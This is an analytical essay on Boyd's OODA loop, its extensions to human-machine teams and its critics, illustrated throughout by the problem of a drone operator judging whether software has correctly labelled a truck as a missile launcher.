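Practitioners surveyed by McCarthy and colleagues did not all accept the loop as a good description of military operations. The researchers were designing a simulated task for experiments on human-AI teams and wanted to know what kind of military work it should resemble. They asked whether the loop was "a good metaphor for how JADC2 operations are conducted" and, if not, what would be better. Seven respondents said yes, two said no, two thought it possible and one did not know.

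The written answers are less decisive than the count. Among the respondents in favour, one thought the loop fitted active operations but not the earlier phases of shaping and deterrence, which are less urgent. Another accepted it "if extended to the theater level", and a third called it "as good as any". The two respondents who answered no did not reject the loop entirely. One, who suggested the six-phase joint targeting process, thought the loop "may be a starting point" but was too simple for operations in which services and allies each run their own cycles. The other would keep the loop for tactical fighting and describe higher levels as a network of people, machines and organisations, linked by relationships and flows of information.

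The network is more useful than the four-step loop for studying identification because it can show who passed a label to whom. However, it leaves out what a person expected to see, and including this is the strength of Boyd's sketch.

One of the undecided respondents called the loop "a good start" but complained that many people use it as "a dashboard crutch", which Boyd had not intended. When asked separately what tasks JADC2 involves, the same person gave the find-to-assess sequence and added that there needed to be more.

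The question favoured the loop because it named no other metaphor and asked only people who rejected the loop to suggest one. JADC2 was also new. When asked how its teams are organised, five of the twelve respondents gave some form of "I don't know", which was among the most common answers. The researchers had told respondents to draw on their experience of planning and command instead. Another item asked whether the simulated task must involve the same kinds of data-gathering, decision and action as operations that use the loop. Most answers were neutral or favourable, but one respondent strongly disagreed, and McCarthy and colleagues listed the loop's role among the topics that needed more discussion.

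### Proposals to extend the loop in 2026

In August 2026, writers at two US military colleges proposed changes to the loop for operations that use AI. The proposals are their own views, not official policy.

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University discuss attempts to influence what people believe. They start from a 2011 framework called dOODAc, which adds "disposition" before observation and "consequence" after action. Disposition covers the biases and the social and institutional influences that people bring to a situation. Boyd had already included much of this in orientation, so the new label adds little. Consequence is more useful because it includes long-term effects, so a record of consequences would have to include the discovery, months after a strike, that the dead were farm workers.

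*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds the concept of "temporal synchronization". The situation keeps changing while a staff works through its cycle, so a decision may rest on conditions that have passed. The paper proposes moving people out of the middle of the cycle. Machines would observe, orient and act at their own speed, within limits that people set, and would sample the environment more often. People would supervise and step in to make the decision itself.

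Murray and colleagues want people to keep "situational interpretation", but they also include orientation among the functions machines can carry out, and they do not resolve this difficulty. A commander who relies on a machine's interpretation has the authority to reject it but may have no independent grounds for doing so. Murray and colleagues offer no experiment that tests the arrangement. Giordano and Annett returned to the subject in October on the US Army's Mad Scientist blog, where *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026) presents their case that command-and-control procedures need an overhaul.

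At the Army War College, White (2026) argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that AI is already dismantling the loop. Observation and orientation merge first, as when an F-35 combines its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Software then starts to anticipate what an opponent will do. In the final stage, which White calls "predict-act", the software acts by itself once its confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold. His examples include the Phalanx gun and the Iron Dome air-defence system, which predict the path of an incoming threat and fire automatically. These are good examples of prediction, but predicting an object's path does not identify the object.

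In a reply below the article, a reader objects to the first step, arguing that a fused picture is better observation and that treating it as orientation means nobody does the orienting. This seems right for identification, because combining five sensors gives the pilot a clearer object, but he still has to ask whether the object makes sense.

More practically, White wants commanders to set the confidence threshold near certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lower it in fast defensive fighting. The threshold would then be an explicit order that people can inspect before a battle. But a confidence score of 95 per cent is useful only if the software is right about 95 times in 100 when it gives that score. White notes that an enemy can feed such software false data, so he recommends teams that try to fool their own side's systems, defaults that favour restraint, and random audits in which staff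 must reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-generated plan.

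## How has the loop been extended to a team of human and machine?

In the 2026 proposals, software performs parts of a single loop. In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a 2018 paper for NATO's Science and Technology Organization, Leslie Blaha instead gives the software its own loop and asks how it should connect with the operator's. Blaha was then a cognitive scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre.

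Boyd wanted commanders to understand an opponent's loop so that they could disrupt it. Blaha points out that the same understanding can help a teammate. Someone who knows how a teammate takes in and interprets events can predict when the teammate will make a mistake or need support. If the teammate is a program, predicting this requires an account of how the program gets from sensor data to its output.

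### A loop for the machine

Blaha keeps the layout and arrows of Boyd's sketch and replaces three of the five elements of orientation. The last column of this table applies her scheme to software that detects vehicles in video.

| Boyd's element | Blaha's machine version | In a vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Chip architecture, the physical layout of the processing | How many frames it can process each second |
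| Cultural traditions | Operating system, which fixes structures, formats and programming languages | Which video formats and other programs it works with |
| Previous experiences | Machine intelligence: trained parameters, databases and algorithms | What it learned from labelled pictures of trucks and launchers |
| New information | The same name, for sensor feeds and changes in the algorithms' internal states | The latest frames |
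| Analyses and synthesis | The same name, for combining results across programs | Matching a detection with a radio intercept |

In the observation stage, the machine takes in sensor data and a running record of its own activity. It can reach several decisions in one pass through the loop. Most of its actions happen inside the computer and change what appears on the operator's display, but it may also turn or refocus a camera, helping to determine what the operator sees.

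The comparison between culture and an operating system is weak for target identification. A unit's habits affect how its analysts judge a truck, but moving a detector from Windows to Linux would not change which trucks it labels as launchers. Retraining it on different pictures or giving it a different list of categories would, but Blaha's scheme puts both under "machine intelligence". That heading therefore covers nearly everything that affects the label, and it obscures the developers' own cultural traditions.

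### A model of the operator

Blaha then adds a sixth element, "Human Models", to the machine's orientation. It would hold mathematical and computational models of the person using the system and have two-way links to the other five elements. Some models would be cognitive architectures such as ACT-R, software that carries out tasks in roughly the way people do. Others would describe the body, for example how fatigue or lack of oxygen affects a pilot.

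Blaha's example is a fighter aircraft that monitors its pilot as well as itself. Engineers already know how to interpret more than 1,000 streams of data about the aircraft. The human models would add estimates of whether the pilot is about to lose consciousness, whether he sounds calm and whether he trusts the drone flying beside him. Blaha thinks only the machine can have this advantage, because engineers can program it with a model of human reasoning but cannot program a person to reason like a machine.

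In target identification, the obvious use of a model of the operator is to predict when they will miss something. Navies have people search sonar images of the seabed for mines and other threats, and a set of images may contain none. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on how fatigue affects people who do this work with automatic cues. A machine with a reliable model of that effect could send a tired operator's images to a colleague for a second look.

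The same model could do harm. Suppose the software predicts that an operator will reject any label with a confidence score below 80 per cent, so it stops showing her those labels. This saves her time, but she can no longer discover that some of the hidden labels were correct. Blaha warns that a machine with a wrong model of its user could make "perfectly logical inferences" from it and still go wrong.

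### Two ways to join the loops

In Blaha's *concurrent* arrangement, the operator and the machine run separate loops at the same time and exchange messages. They share a goal, but not memory or processing, and they handle information in different "languages". A message from the machine is one of many inputs to the operator's observation stage, and she deals with it when she next returns to that stage. Each can work at their own pace, but a message may arrive late or go unread. An operator and a drone sent into defended airspace might have to work like this for hours with very little contact.

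In the *integrated* arrangement, each agent's actions become the other's observations. The operator observes the machine's display, and the machine observes her clicks and commands. Blaha expects this arrangement wherever people experience events only through machines, as satellite controllers and network defenders do. If either agent drops out, the joint activity stops. The system may then fall back on concurrent loops, for instance during a shift change, but the machine gets no information that only a person could supply until the new operators arrive.

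Because the integrated operator depends heavily on the display, Blaha wants the display to show the machine's decision stage as well as its action. The operator would then see the options the software evaluated, not only the one it selected.

Her slides for the July 2018 meeting, *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Decision Making*, sort teams differently. In a "sequential" team, the human and machine take turns, as in a power-grid control room. In an "input/output" team, one only provides input to the other, as a heart-rate monitor does. In a "merge" team, both work at once and the system pools their results; her examples include some tools for intelligence analysis. Pooling is interesting for identification because the operator could record a judgement of a vehicle before seeing the software's.

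### One truck in both arrangements

Suppose a drone films a truck that stops under some trees. Software draws a box around the truck and labels it "missile launcher, 91%", and an operator has to judge whether the label is right.

With concurrent loops, the operator is already watching the video when the label arrives. She has seen the truck drive up from a farm, and she can look at what is on its bed. If two men are unloading sacks, she has evidence against the label that didn't come from the software. She sends the machine a message, "probably a farm truck", and the software may use it or keep its original label until the next update.

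When the loops are integrated and there is no video, the operator sees an icon on a map with the label, score, time and coordinates. She clicks "confirm" or "reject", and the system uses that click as its next observation. If it records a confirmation as an established fact, a colleague on the next shift may see "confirmed launcher" and mistake it for a second opinion, although nobody has looked at the truck.

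| Question | With the raw video | With only the machine's output |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vehicle inside the box? | She can look | She cannot tell |
| Does its shape fit the label? | She can compare it with launchers she knows | She has only the label and the score |
| What was it doing before the detection? | She can replay the video | She can check only if the system kept a track |
| Did the software miss other vehicles? | She may spot them | She cannot tell |
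| Does the label fit other reports, the map and the no-strike list? | She can compare them | She can compare them |
| Who owns the truck? | The video rarely settles this | The label does not settle this |

Signal detection theory describes the loss more precisely. If the score is her only evidence, the operator can change her criterion by requiring 95 per cent instead of 90, but she cannot raise her sensitivity (d′), her ability to tell launchers from lorries, above the software's. The video gives her a chance to do better, as would a report from someone on the ground.

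A designer could restore part of this by attaching a cropped picture of the truck to the icon. The operator could then check the truck's shape, but not the vehicles the software ignored or the drive from the farm. Highlighting the pixels that most affected the label might also reveal an obvious mistake, such as a label that depends on a tree's shadow. The more open display Blaha calls for helps with some of these checks, but everything on it still comes from the system the operator is supposed to be checking.

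Even the concurrent arrangement does not guarantee independent evidence. The operator and the software rely on the same camera, so smoke or a plywood decoy may mislead both. Blaha's diagram separates the two processes but doesn't show whether they use the same sensor.

### "In the loop" refers to another loop

Officials usually describe the person's place in such a system with three other phrases. An operator is *in the loop* if the system waits for her approval before it continues. She is *on the loop* if it continues by itself while she watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if it acts without her approval or supervision.

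The loop in these phrases is a control loop, like that of a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The phrases describe where a person can intervene in that loop. Boyd's loop does not depend on control over a machine, so someone with no say over a weapon still has an OODA loop, and so does the truck driver.

Researchers who study operators also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost track of what the automation is doing. An officer who must press "approve" before every strike is in the loop under the rules, but he is out of the loop in this sense if he has approved forty labels in a row without looking at a picture.

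Blaha calls this loss of awareness the major cause of failures in human-machine teams, and she objects that people usually blame only the operator. In her scheme, the machine can also be out of the loop. If the operator's message about the sacks never arrives, the software continues with incomplete observations.

### Which work to automate

"In", "on" and "out" each describe a whole system, but most systems automate some tasks fully and others hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a more precise vocabulary. They distinguish four types of automation according to the work it does:

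- *Information acquisition*: software filters the drone's video and draws the operator's attention to the truck.
- *Information analysis*: software combines the evidence and labels the truck a launcher.
- *Decision selection*: software recommends a strike and a weapon.
- *Action implementation*: software sends the coordinates to the weapon or releases it.

Each type can run at a low or a high level. At a low level of decision selection, the software lists several options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the operator objects, and at the highest, it acts without consulting the operator. A system can therefore automate much of the analysis while leaving the strike entirely to people.

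The four types resemble the four stages of the OODA loop, but information analysis is narrower than orientation. A detector can complete its analysis by producing a label, whereas orientation includes how the analyst interprets that label.

Unlike Blaha's diagram, this vocabulary has generated a prediction that researchers have tested. A system has a higher *degree of automation* if it takes over later types of work, or the same work at a higher level. The prediction is that a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails. Its supporters call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that the operator loses situation awareness, her grasp of what is happening. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that people who take over from failed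 automation can be slower or less accurate than people who had no automated help.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and her co-authors, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, counting a difference in performance only if it was statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

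In the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, the average was +0.51, so more automation usually helped. In the nine experiments where the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. For situation awareness, the average was −0.29 across 11 experiments, but four found no effect and two found the opposite. Workload tended to fall with more automation, but the result was weak and narrowly missed statistical significance.

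The result most relevant to targeting comes from six experiments that crossed the boundary from information analysis to decision selection. In these, the benefit in routine work rose to +0.68 and the harm after a breakdown to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. They suggested that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation.

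The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students and only three used experts. The automation in these experiments usually failed by stopping, which an operator notices. A detector that labels a farm truck as a launcher keeps running, so its error is harder to notice. The meta-analysis counted accepting such wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, and its evidence on situation awareness was more mixed.

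### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks would hold for skilled people in complex jobs. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the prediction with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and by the study's own measure their situation awareness improved.

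Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the software supporting the operators kept working. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, and it tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. When asked directly, the operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

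The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it also applies to targeting. An enemy launcher that suddenly moves is, like the stuck valve, an outside event that working software can help with, whereas a false label is a failure of the software itself. The simulator study did not include such a failure. But the reply does not supply the missing evidence either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the effect applies to complex real work. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers should study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of "constrained artificial situations".

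*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a laboratory experiment that did involve a weapon. It compared manual control with two kinds of automation. In partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under manual control and responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The study therefore recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot. The result fits the 2014 finding about choosing actions, but it concerns the pilots' alertness. The computer identified the target in both automated conditions, so faster responses do not show that a pilot would have caught a wrong identification.

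### Changing the number of checks

All the arrangements so far fix the operator's role in advance. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes to vary that role from one target to the next. They expect a large war to produce "thousands of targets a day", and if analysts must inspect every detection, a queue will form while the targets move or fire.

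Their solution is a controller that decides how much human checking each detection gets. It uses the detector's confidence score and the commander's tolerance for risk, which he sets with a dial. He might turn it down in a city full of civilians and up when the enemy is about to overrun his troops. The controller then selects one of three procedures:

- With *maximum* involvement, a person verifies the output of every stage.
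- With *moderate* involvement, a person steps in only if the detector's confidence or the estimate of risk to civilians and friendly troops misses a strict threshold.
- With *minimum* involvement, software does everything up to the final approval.

A human officer always gives that final approval.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. Suppose the detector's confidence is 66 out of 100 and the commander's risk tolerance is 33. In the example that Lowrance and colleagues give, 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". Four rules therefore apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule has a value for human involvement, with 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If one of the four rules calls for the minimum, one for the maximum and two for moderate involvement, the controller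 calculates

0.25 × (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this detection gets moderate checking. The method avoids abrupt jumps, whereas a hard cut-off at 66 would give a detection that scored 65 quite different treatment from one that scored 67.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the confidence score. A typical detector gives a score to each category it knows, and the scores add up to 1. If the categories are tanks, launchers and lorries, an unfamiliar farm machine will still get a score for each, and one of them may be high. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that detectors make mistakes when new pictures differ from the training data, for instance in winter after training on summer images. The controller would still reduce the checking whenever the score is high, even if the detector is wrong.

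Missed targets are a separate problem, because the controller acts only on what the detector has found. Under the proposal, analysts look for missed targets by spot-checking the raw images. The proposal calls a missed target "even worse" than a false detection. That is a reasonable view for a commander under fire, but not for the people in a truck that the detector has mislabelled.

Much then depends on the officer who gives final approval. One officer handling 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Lowrance and colleagues would share the work among several officers and headquarters. Under minimum involvement, though, the approving officer may be the first person to consider the target. In that case, a human is in the loop for the strike but not for the identification. If the officer sees only the software's summary, he is in the same position as the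 operator with the map icon.

### Diagrams without experiments

Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments with their controller to future work, and Blaha reports no experiments either. She presents her loops as a conceptual language for reasoning about teams and says she does not claim "a single definitive solution". Her scheme is useful for reminding designers to ask what information the machine has about its user, but it includes no estimate of how many more correct identifications a team would make.

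Barton and Chuprevich (2022) take a related approach in *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. They draw causal-loop diagrams of two incidents in which US forces shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, using arrows to show how one factor raises or lowers another. They then add an AI teammate to the diagrams, in one case to authenticate an aircraft's identity. The diagrams suggest where a machine might have helped, but they cannot show whether it would have identified the aircraft correctly.

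Testing Blaha's two arrangements would not be very difficult. An experimenter could show trained operators the same set of vehicles, some with video and a label and others with the label alone, and make a known share of the labels wrong. Comparing d′ between the two conditions would show how much the video helps. A third group could judge each vehicle before seeing the label, as in a "merge" team. To test the model of the operator, the experimenter would have to switch it on and off while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

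## Is the loop a sound description of how a person thinks?

Designers who give a program an OODA loop to match its user's loop assume that the user thinks in one. Several researchers who study command doubt this. They accept that people observe, interpret, decide and act, but they deny that people do these things one after another, or argue that the list omits something important, such as what the person is trying to achieve. Most of them have drawn their own loop to replace Boyd's.

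### The division that reacts too fast

Jim Storr, a British Army officer, made the bluntest objection. Richards (2020) quotes it in *Boyd's OODA Loop* from a dissertation on Boyd by the Dutch air force officer Frans Osinga.

According to Storr, a division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one. If it had to finish each stage before starting the next, its loop would last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions reacted far faster than that in the 1991 Gulf War and later operations. Storr concludes that "there is no OODA loop" and that forces observe, orient and act all the time but make decisions only occasionally.

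Planning tomorrow's operation during today's would let the staff start a new one every 24 hours instead of every 36, but it would not help with a surprise. If enemy tanks appear at noon, a staff that needs 12 hours to plan will respond at midnight. A defender of the four-step loop may reply that each battalion in the division runs its own shorter loop, as Marine Corps doctrine allows. But suppose a battalion commander sees the tanks, already knows what the division wants and attacks at one o'clock. This illustrates Storr's point that the division can react without going through its own loop.

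His description also fits an analyst who watches a truck on drone video for forty minutes. She observes throughout, and her opinion of the truck may shift several times. She asks the drone's crew twice for a better angle. She makes perhaps one formal decision, to nominate the truck as a target. It is hard to say how many loops she has completed. Richards similarly doubts that anyone has completed orientation "in any meaningful sense" before updating their mental models.

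However, Storr's evidence is about organisations. A division can react without going through the stages in order even if each of its officers thinks in stages, so the argument is stronger against the loop as a description of command than as a description of thought.

### Goals and mental models

David Bryant, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, took up the psychology directly. Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, argues that the loop is "outdated as a model of human cognition". He draws on four themes from cognitive science:

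- People pursue goals that they set for themselves.
- They construct what they perceive, using what they already know to select and interpret what reaches their senses.
- They represent a situation in a *mental model*, whose parts and connections stand for those of the real thing.
- They solve problems better when they question their own reasoning.

Bryant finds no explicit place for any of this in the four-step loop. Because the loop begins with observation, it depicts a commander who reacts to events, whereas a real commander starts with a goal. In a second paper, *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model* (2004), he adds that the loop makes information seem to flow in by itself. He thinks this view may have encouraged armed forces to treat more data as the cure for poor command. Boyd had complained about the same cure in 1987.

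Bryant's history of the loop is less reliable than his psychology. He dates the loop to the mid-1950s and contrasts it with later advances, but it is more recent than that, since Boyd was still describing only three stages in 1978. Two of the works Bryant cites for the newer view, on problem solving (1972) and mental models (1983), were published before Boyd finished *Patterns of Conflict* in 1986. If the loop leaves out goals, however, that omission matters regardless of the loop's age.

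Bryant's replacement is the critique-explore-compare-adapt (CECA) loop, which is built around two mental models. The *conceptual model* is the plan, or "how you want it to be". It is a series of states the commander wants to bring about, ending with the goal. The *situation model* is "how it currently is". In the *critique* phase, staff ask what must be true for the plan to work. In *explore*, they try to find out whether those things are true, and they also filter reports they didn't request. In *compare*, they look for differences between the two models. In *adapt*, they ignore the differences, change their methods or change the goal.

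Action continues alongside the phases rather than being one of them, and the plan drives it. Bryant thus agrees with Storr that people do not stop acting to observe.

### One truck in Bryant's loop

Suppose a military staff plans to destroy missile launchers hidden in a valley before the launchers can fire on a port. Software labels one truck there a missile launcher, and the staff must decide whether the label is correct.

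In their conceptual model, they locate the launchers by Tuesday and destroy them by Thursday, and the port stays open. The model depends on the assumption that heavy vehicles moving through the valley at night are launchers.

In the critique phase, the staff ask what would show that the assumption is wrong for this truck. An engineer points out that a loaded launcher weighs about 40 tonnes and that the farm bridge at the end of the valley would collapse under it. If the truck crossed that bridge, it is not a loaded launcher.

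In the explore phase, they use that question to guide their search and ask for the earlier video of the truck's journey. Bryant calls such a search a "directed telescope", a term he takes from the historian Martin van Creveld, who used it for the trusted aides whom commanders sent to see something first-hand. Meanwhile, the filter passes on any other report that affects the plan, such as a new air-defence radar on the ridge.

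The video shows the truck crossing the bridge. When the staff compare the models, they find a light truck in the situation model where the conceptual model has a launcher. This difference is not trivial, so they have to adapt by dropping the truck from the target list and starting to check the routes of other vehicles. If they find that many other trucks also crossed the bridge, they may have to question whether the valley contains any launchers and abandon the original goal.

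The most useful step is for the staff to state, before they collect anything, what would prove the label wrong. Bryant holds that evidence against a belief is worth more than evidence for it, because it forces people to change their plans. In signal detection terms, evidence from the bridge improves the staff's sensitivity (d′), since farm trucks can cross it and loaded launchers cannot. Requiring a higher confidence score would only have moved their criterion for accepting the label.

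The weak part of Bryant's loop is the filter, which is meant to keep anything irrelevant to the plan out of the situation model. A weekly market beside the road doesn't affect whether a missile can destroy a launcher, so reports of it might never reach the staff unless sparing civilians is part of the plan. Bryant acknowledges that people who look only for what their plan calls for risk being surprised, which he considers at least as bad as having too much information. People can use his loop to discuss how to balance these risks, but it doesn't specify how much to filter out.

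It is also unclear whether this model describes how people do think or how they should. Bryant presents it as a description of how people naturally think, yet he also cites research finding that people often don't think critically enough. If so, a loop that begins with critique describes good staff work rather than ordinary thought. In his slides, Bryant lists as an advantage that researchers can test the loop's explicit assumptions, but the 2004 paper reports no such test.

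### Stages too coarse for a designer

Two other Canadian researchers, Robert Rousseau and Richard Breton, examined the loop in 2004 from a designer's point of view. "Orient" names a result but gives no procedure for reaching it, so a designer cannot learn from it what information the stage needs, what it should produce or how to tell when it is complete. Bryant similarly complains that the loop does not specify how to carry out its processes.

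Rousseau and Breton's *modular* loop, or M-OODA, keeps four stages but renames them by function: gathering data, understanding the situation, selecting an action and implementing it. Each stage is a module with a *process* that does the work, a *state* that is the product, and a *control* that checks whether the product is good enough. The control may pass the product on, run the process again or request more from an earlier module, so work can move backwards as well as forwards.

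In the understanding module, the process might compare the truck's outline with those of known launchers. The resulting state is "launcher, fairly sure". The control checks "fairly sure" against the certainty the commander requires and the time left, then requests another picture. This gives the criterion a definite place, which neither the four-step loop nor Boyd's sketch provides. It also lets a designer assign the process to software and the control to a person.

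A defender of Boyd could reply that people are not modular in this way. An analyst who expects a launcher may look at the truck's roof and never at its load, without any module having requested it. Boyd's implicit guidance and control covers this effect of expectation on attention, which a scheme built on explicit requests between modules can easily leave out. Rousseau and Breton's loop is better than Boyd's for designing a system, but it isn't clearly a better description of how the person using that system thinks.

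### Delays and the commander's purpose

Berndt Brehmer, of the Swedish National Defence College, approached the loop through cybernetics, the study of systems that steer by feedback. He thought Boyd's loop drew attention to the time people spend deciding and away from other delays. An order takes time to reach a unit, the unit's action takes time to have an effect, and a report of the effect takes time to come back. The loop also includes no mission by which a commander could judge what to do or when to stop.

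His *dynamic* OODA loop starts from a mission. Staff collect information, make sense of it in light of the mission, plan and issue orders. The orders lead to military activity, and sensors report its effects. Delays can occur at any stage, and the work ends when the force accomplishes the mission or someone withdraws it.

The delays matter a great deal for identification. Suppose an analyst takes two minutes to identify a launcher correctly, and the missile arrives 25 minutes later. By then the launcher has driven off and a bus has parked in its place. Deciding twice as fast would have cut the total only from 27 minutes to 26. Late feedback also lets mistakes repeat. If she mislabels a farm truck and the correction takes six hours to arrive, she may have mislabelled thirty more by then.

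Brehmer's approach led to some laboratory work. In *Sensemaking in the Fog of War*, Jensen and Brehmer report an experiment on how command teams "arrive at a basis for action", which takes the place of orientation in Boyd's loop. Engineers have also used Brehmer's loop. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) base a design for command systems that include AI on it, because it makes each function explicit. They judge Boyd's loop "sound as a theory of winning and losing" but insufficient for this purpose, partly because it puts too much weight on speed.

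Sensemaking is still a single box in Brehmer's diagram. He describes what a command system has to do, but he explains an individual officer's thinking about as little as Boyd did.

*OODA Loop 2.0*, a Marine officer's thesis (Kennedy, 2021), finds another omission in the loop. It argues that Boyd concentrated on orientation and gave comparatively little attention to observation, the first step. Observations now arrive through sensors and networks that can introduce errors, by accident or because an enemy has tampered with them, so an analyst can no longer take them at face value.

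### The reply: critics have the wrong loop

Richards and Osinga answer that most critics attack a loop Boyd never drew. Osinga (2005), in *Science, Strategy and War*, distinguishes Boyd's idea from a "popularized interpretation" in which the faster side wins, and the publisher of the book version says it shows the common reading is "incomplete". Richards gives Storr's objection as the most important reason why a simple circle fails, but argues that it does not apply to Boyd's sketch, where orientation can lead straight to action.

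Other officers have defended Boyd in the same way. In 2011 two retired Army colonels, Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff, proposed abandoning the loop. Dave Lyle replied in *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the colonels and their opponents were both right, because the two sides were talking about different loops. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, agree that the colonels' case holds only against the "shorthand" version, and they quote Boyd's remark that "You're always orienting."

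This defence is harder to apply to Bryant. His 2004 paper draws the four-step circle, but he knew of Boyd's sketch, because a slide from the same presentation reproduces it. He did not address the sketch in the paper's text. In a note to *Rethinking OODA* (2009), the journal version of his argument, he concedes that Boyd "probably did not intend" to exclude the influence of existing knowledge on perception.

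The defence is a good one as far as it goes, but it does not meet every objection.

| Objection | Against the four-step loop | Against Boyd's sketch |
|---|---|---|
| People observe and act continuously | Holds | Mostly fails, since people can act without an explicit decision |
| What people know shapes what they perceive | Holds | Fails, since orientation steers observation |
| The loop has no mental models | Holds | Mostly fails, since orientation contains beliefs and experience |
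| The loop has no goal or mission | Holds | Holds, since no element stands for purpose |
| The stages are too coarse for design | Holds | Holds, since the extra paths come with no procedures |
| The loop has no delays | Holds | Holds, since no path has a duration |

Boyd's defenders have tried to fill some of these gaps. Richards advises leaders to have an explicit reason for every action, which they can share with subordinates as the "commander's intent". This is sensible, but it adds a purpose that the sketch doesn't contain.

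Greenwood and Hoffman propose a new model for strategists, with the stages "discovery", "design", "decide" and "disseminate/monitor". They include risk explicitly and acknowledge that Boyd did not. For target identification, this omission may be the most serious gap. Boyd's sketch does not distinguish the harm of killing three farmers from the harm of missing a launcher, so someone following it has no reason to demand more evidence in one case than in the other.

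### Did Boyd teach the circle?

The defence's historical claim is much weaker. Richards writes that Boyd never described the loop "as a sequential process in any of his presentations on competitive strategy". Yet on the same page he writes that Boyd left the loop undefined for about 20 years and, while giving his briefings, "would informally describe it very much as in" the circular diagram. Both statements can be true only if a presentation means the slides without the talk, which is an unconvincing distinction because Boyd explained his slides for hours at a time.

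The record of the earlier briefings supports the second statement, since Boyd was still explaining the stages as successive steps in 1989. Although Boyd never drew the circle, he taught the idea that Storr attacked, and armed forces adopted it from him, so Storr's target was not a straw man.

*Boyd’s Really Real OODA Loop*, a 2012 note on Richards's website, offers a better reconciliation. "Destruction and Creation" describes a cycle in which people build concepts, so the circular loop is "in a sense, built into it". The later briefings advise people facing an opponent to use those concepts implicitly whenever they can. On this reading, Boyd thought that people go through the loop when they learn but mostly act without it.

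Richards develops the idea in his 2020 article. The circle remains in the sketch as a "learning loop" of observation, analysis and synthesis, hypothesis and test. People use this loop to add to the actions they can later perform without stopping to decide. This answers Storr rather well. A division can react in an hour because its officers have spent years going through the learning loop in exercises and debriefings.

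The answer works less well for identification, because the loop often lacks feedback. A pilot who tries a new turn learns within seconds whether it worked, but an analyst who labels a truck as a launcher may never find out what it was. She can repeat the task a thousand times and become more confident without getting better at it. Training with known answers would provide useful feedback if the trucks in training resembled those in the war.

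### What could contradict the sketch?

Boyd added paths to his model, which let him escape much of the criticism of the circle but also made the model harder to prove wrong. Suppose a researcher tells one group of analysts that launchers have been seen in a valley, tells another group nothing, and then has both groups judge the same trucks.

The sketch fits every possible result of this comparison, so no result would support it. If the first group reports more launchers, orientation has guided what they observed. If the groups give the same answers, new information has outweighed the warning. If the first group reports fewer launchers, earlier false alarms may have made them wary of such warnings, and previous experience is also part of orientation.

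Boyd's diagram, as Air University prints it, has seven of the twelve possible direct paths between its four stages. No path runs from observation straight to decision or action, from decision straight to orientation, or from action straight to orientation or decision. These gaps might seem to make the diagram testable. If people sometimes act on what they see before interpreting it, the diagram is missing a direct path from observation to action.

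A flinch at a sudden flash looks like such a case, but Boyd's defenders disagree about it. Richards accepts that true reflexes exist but says they "are not part of Boyd's framework", which removes the counterexample by definition. Lyle treats implicit guidance and control as a reflex-like link between observation and action that lies outside orientation. The diagram supports Richards, since both implicit paths start from orientation. But if two informed admirers can read the same arrow in opposite ways, an experimenter would have trouble knowing what result to look for.

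The pairs of stages that the loop does not link directly offer little more to test. Any stage can still influence any other through a third, so a researcher who seemed to find a direct link missing from the model would have to rule out every indirect route.

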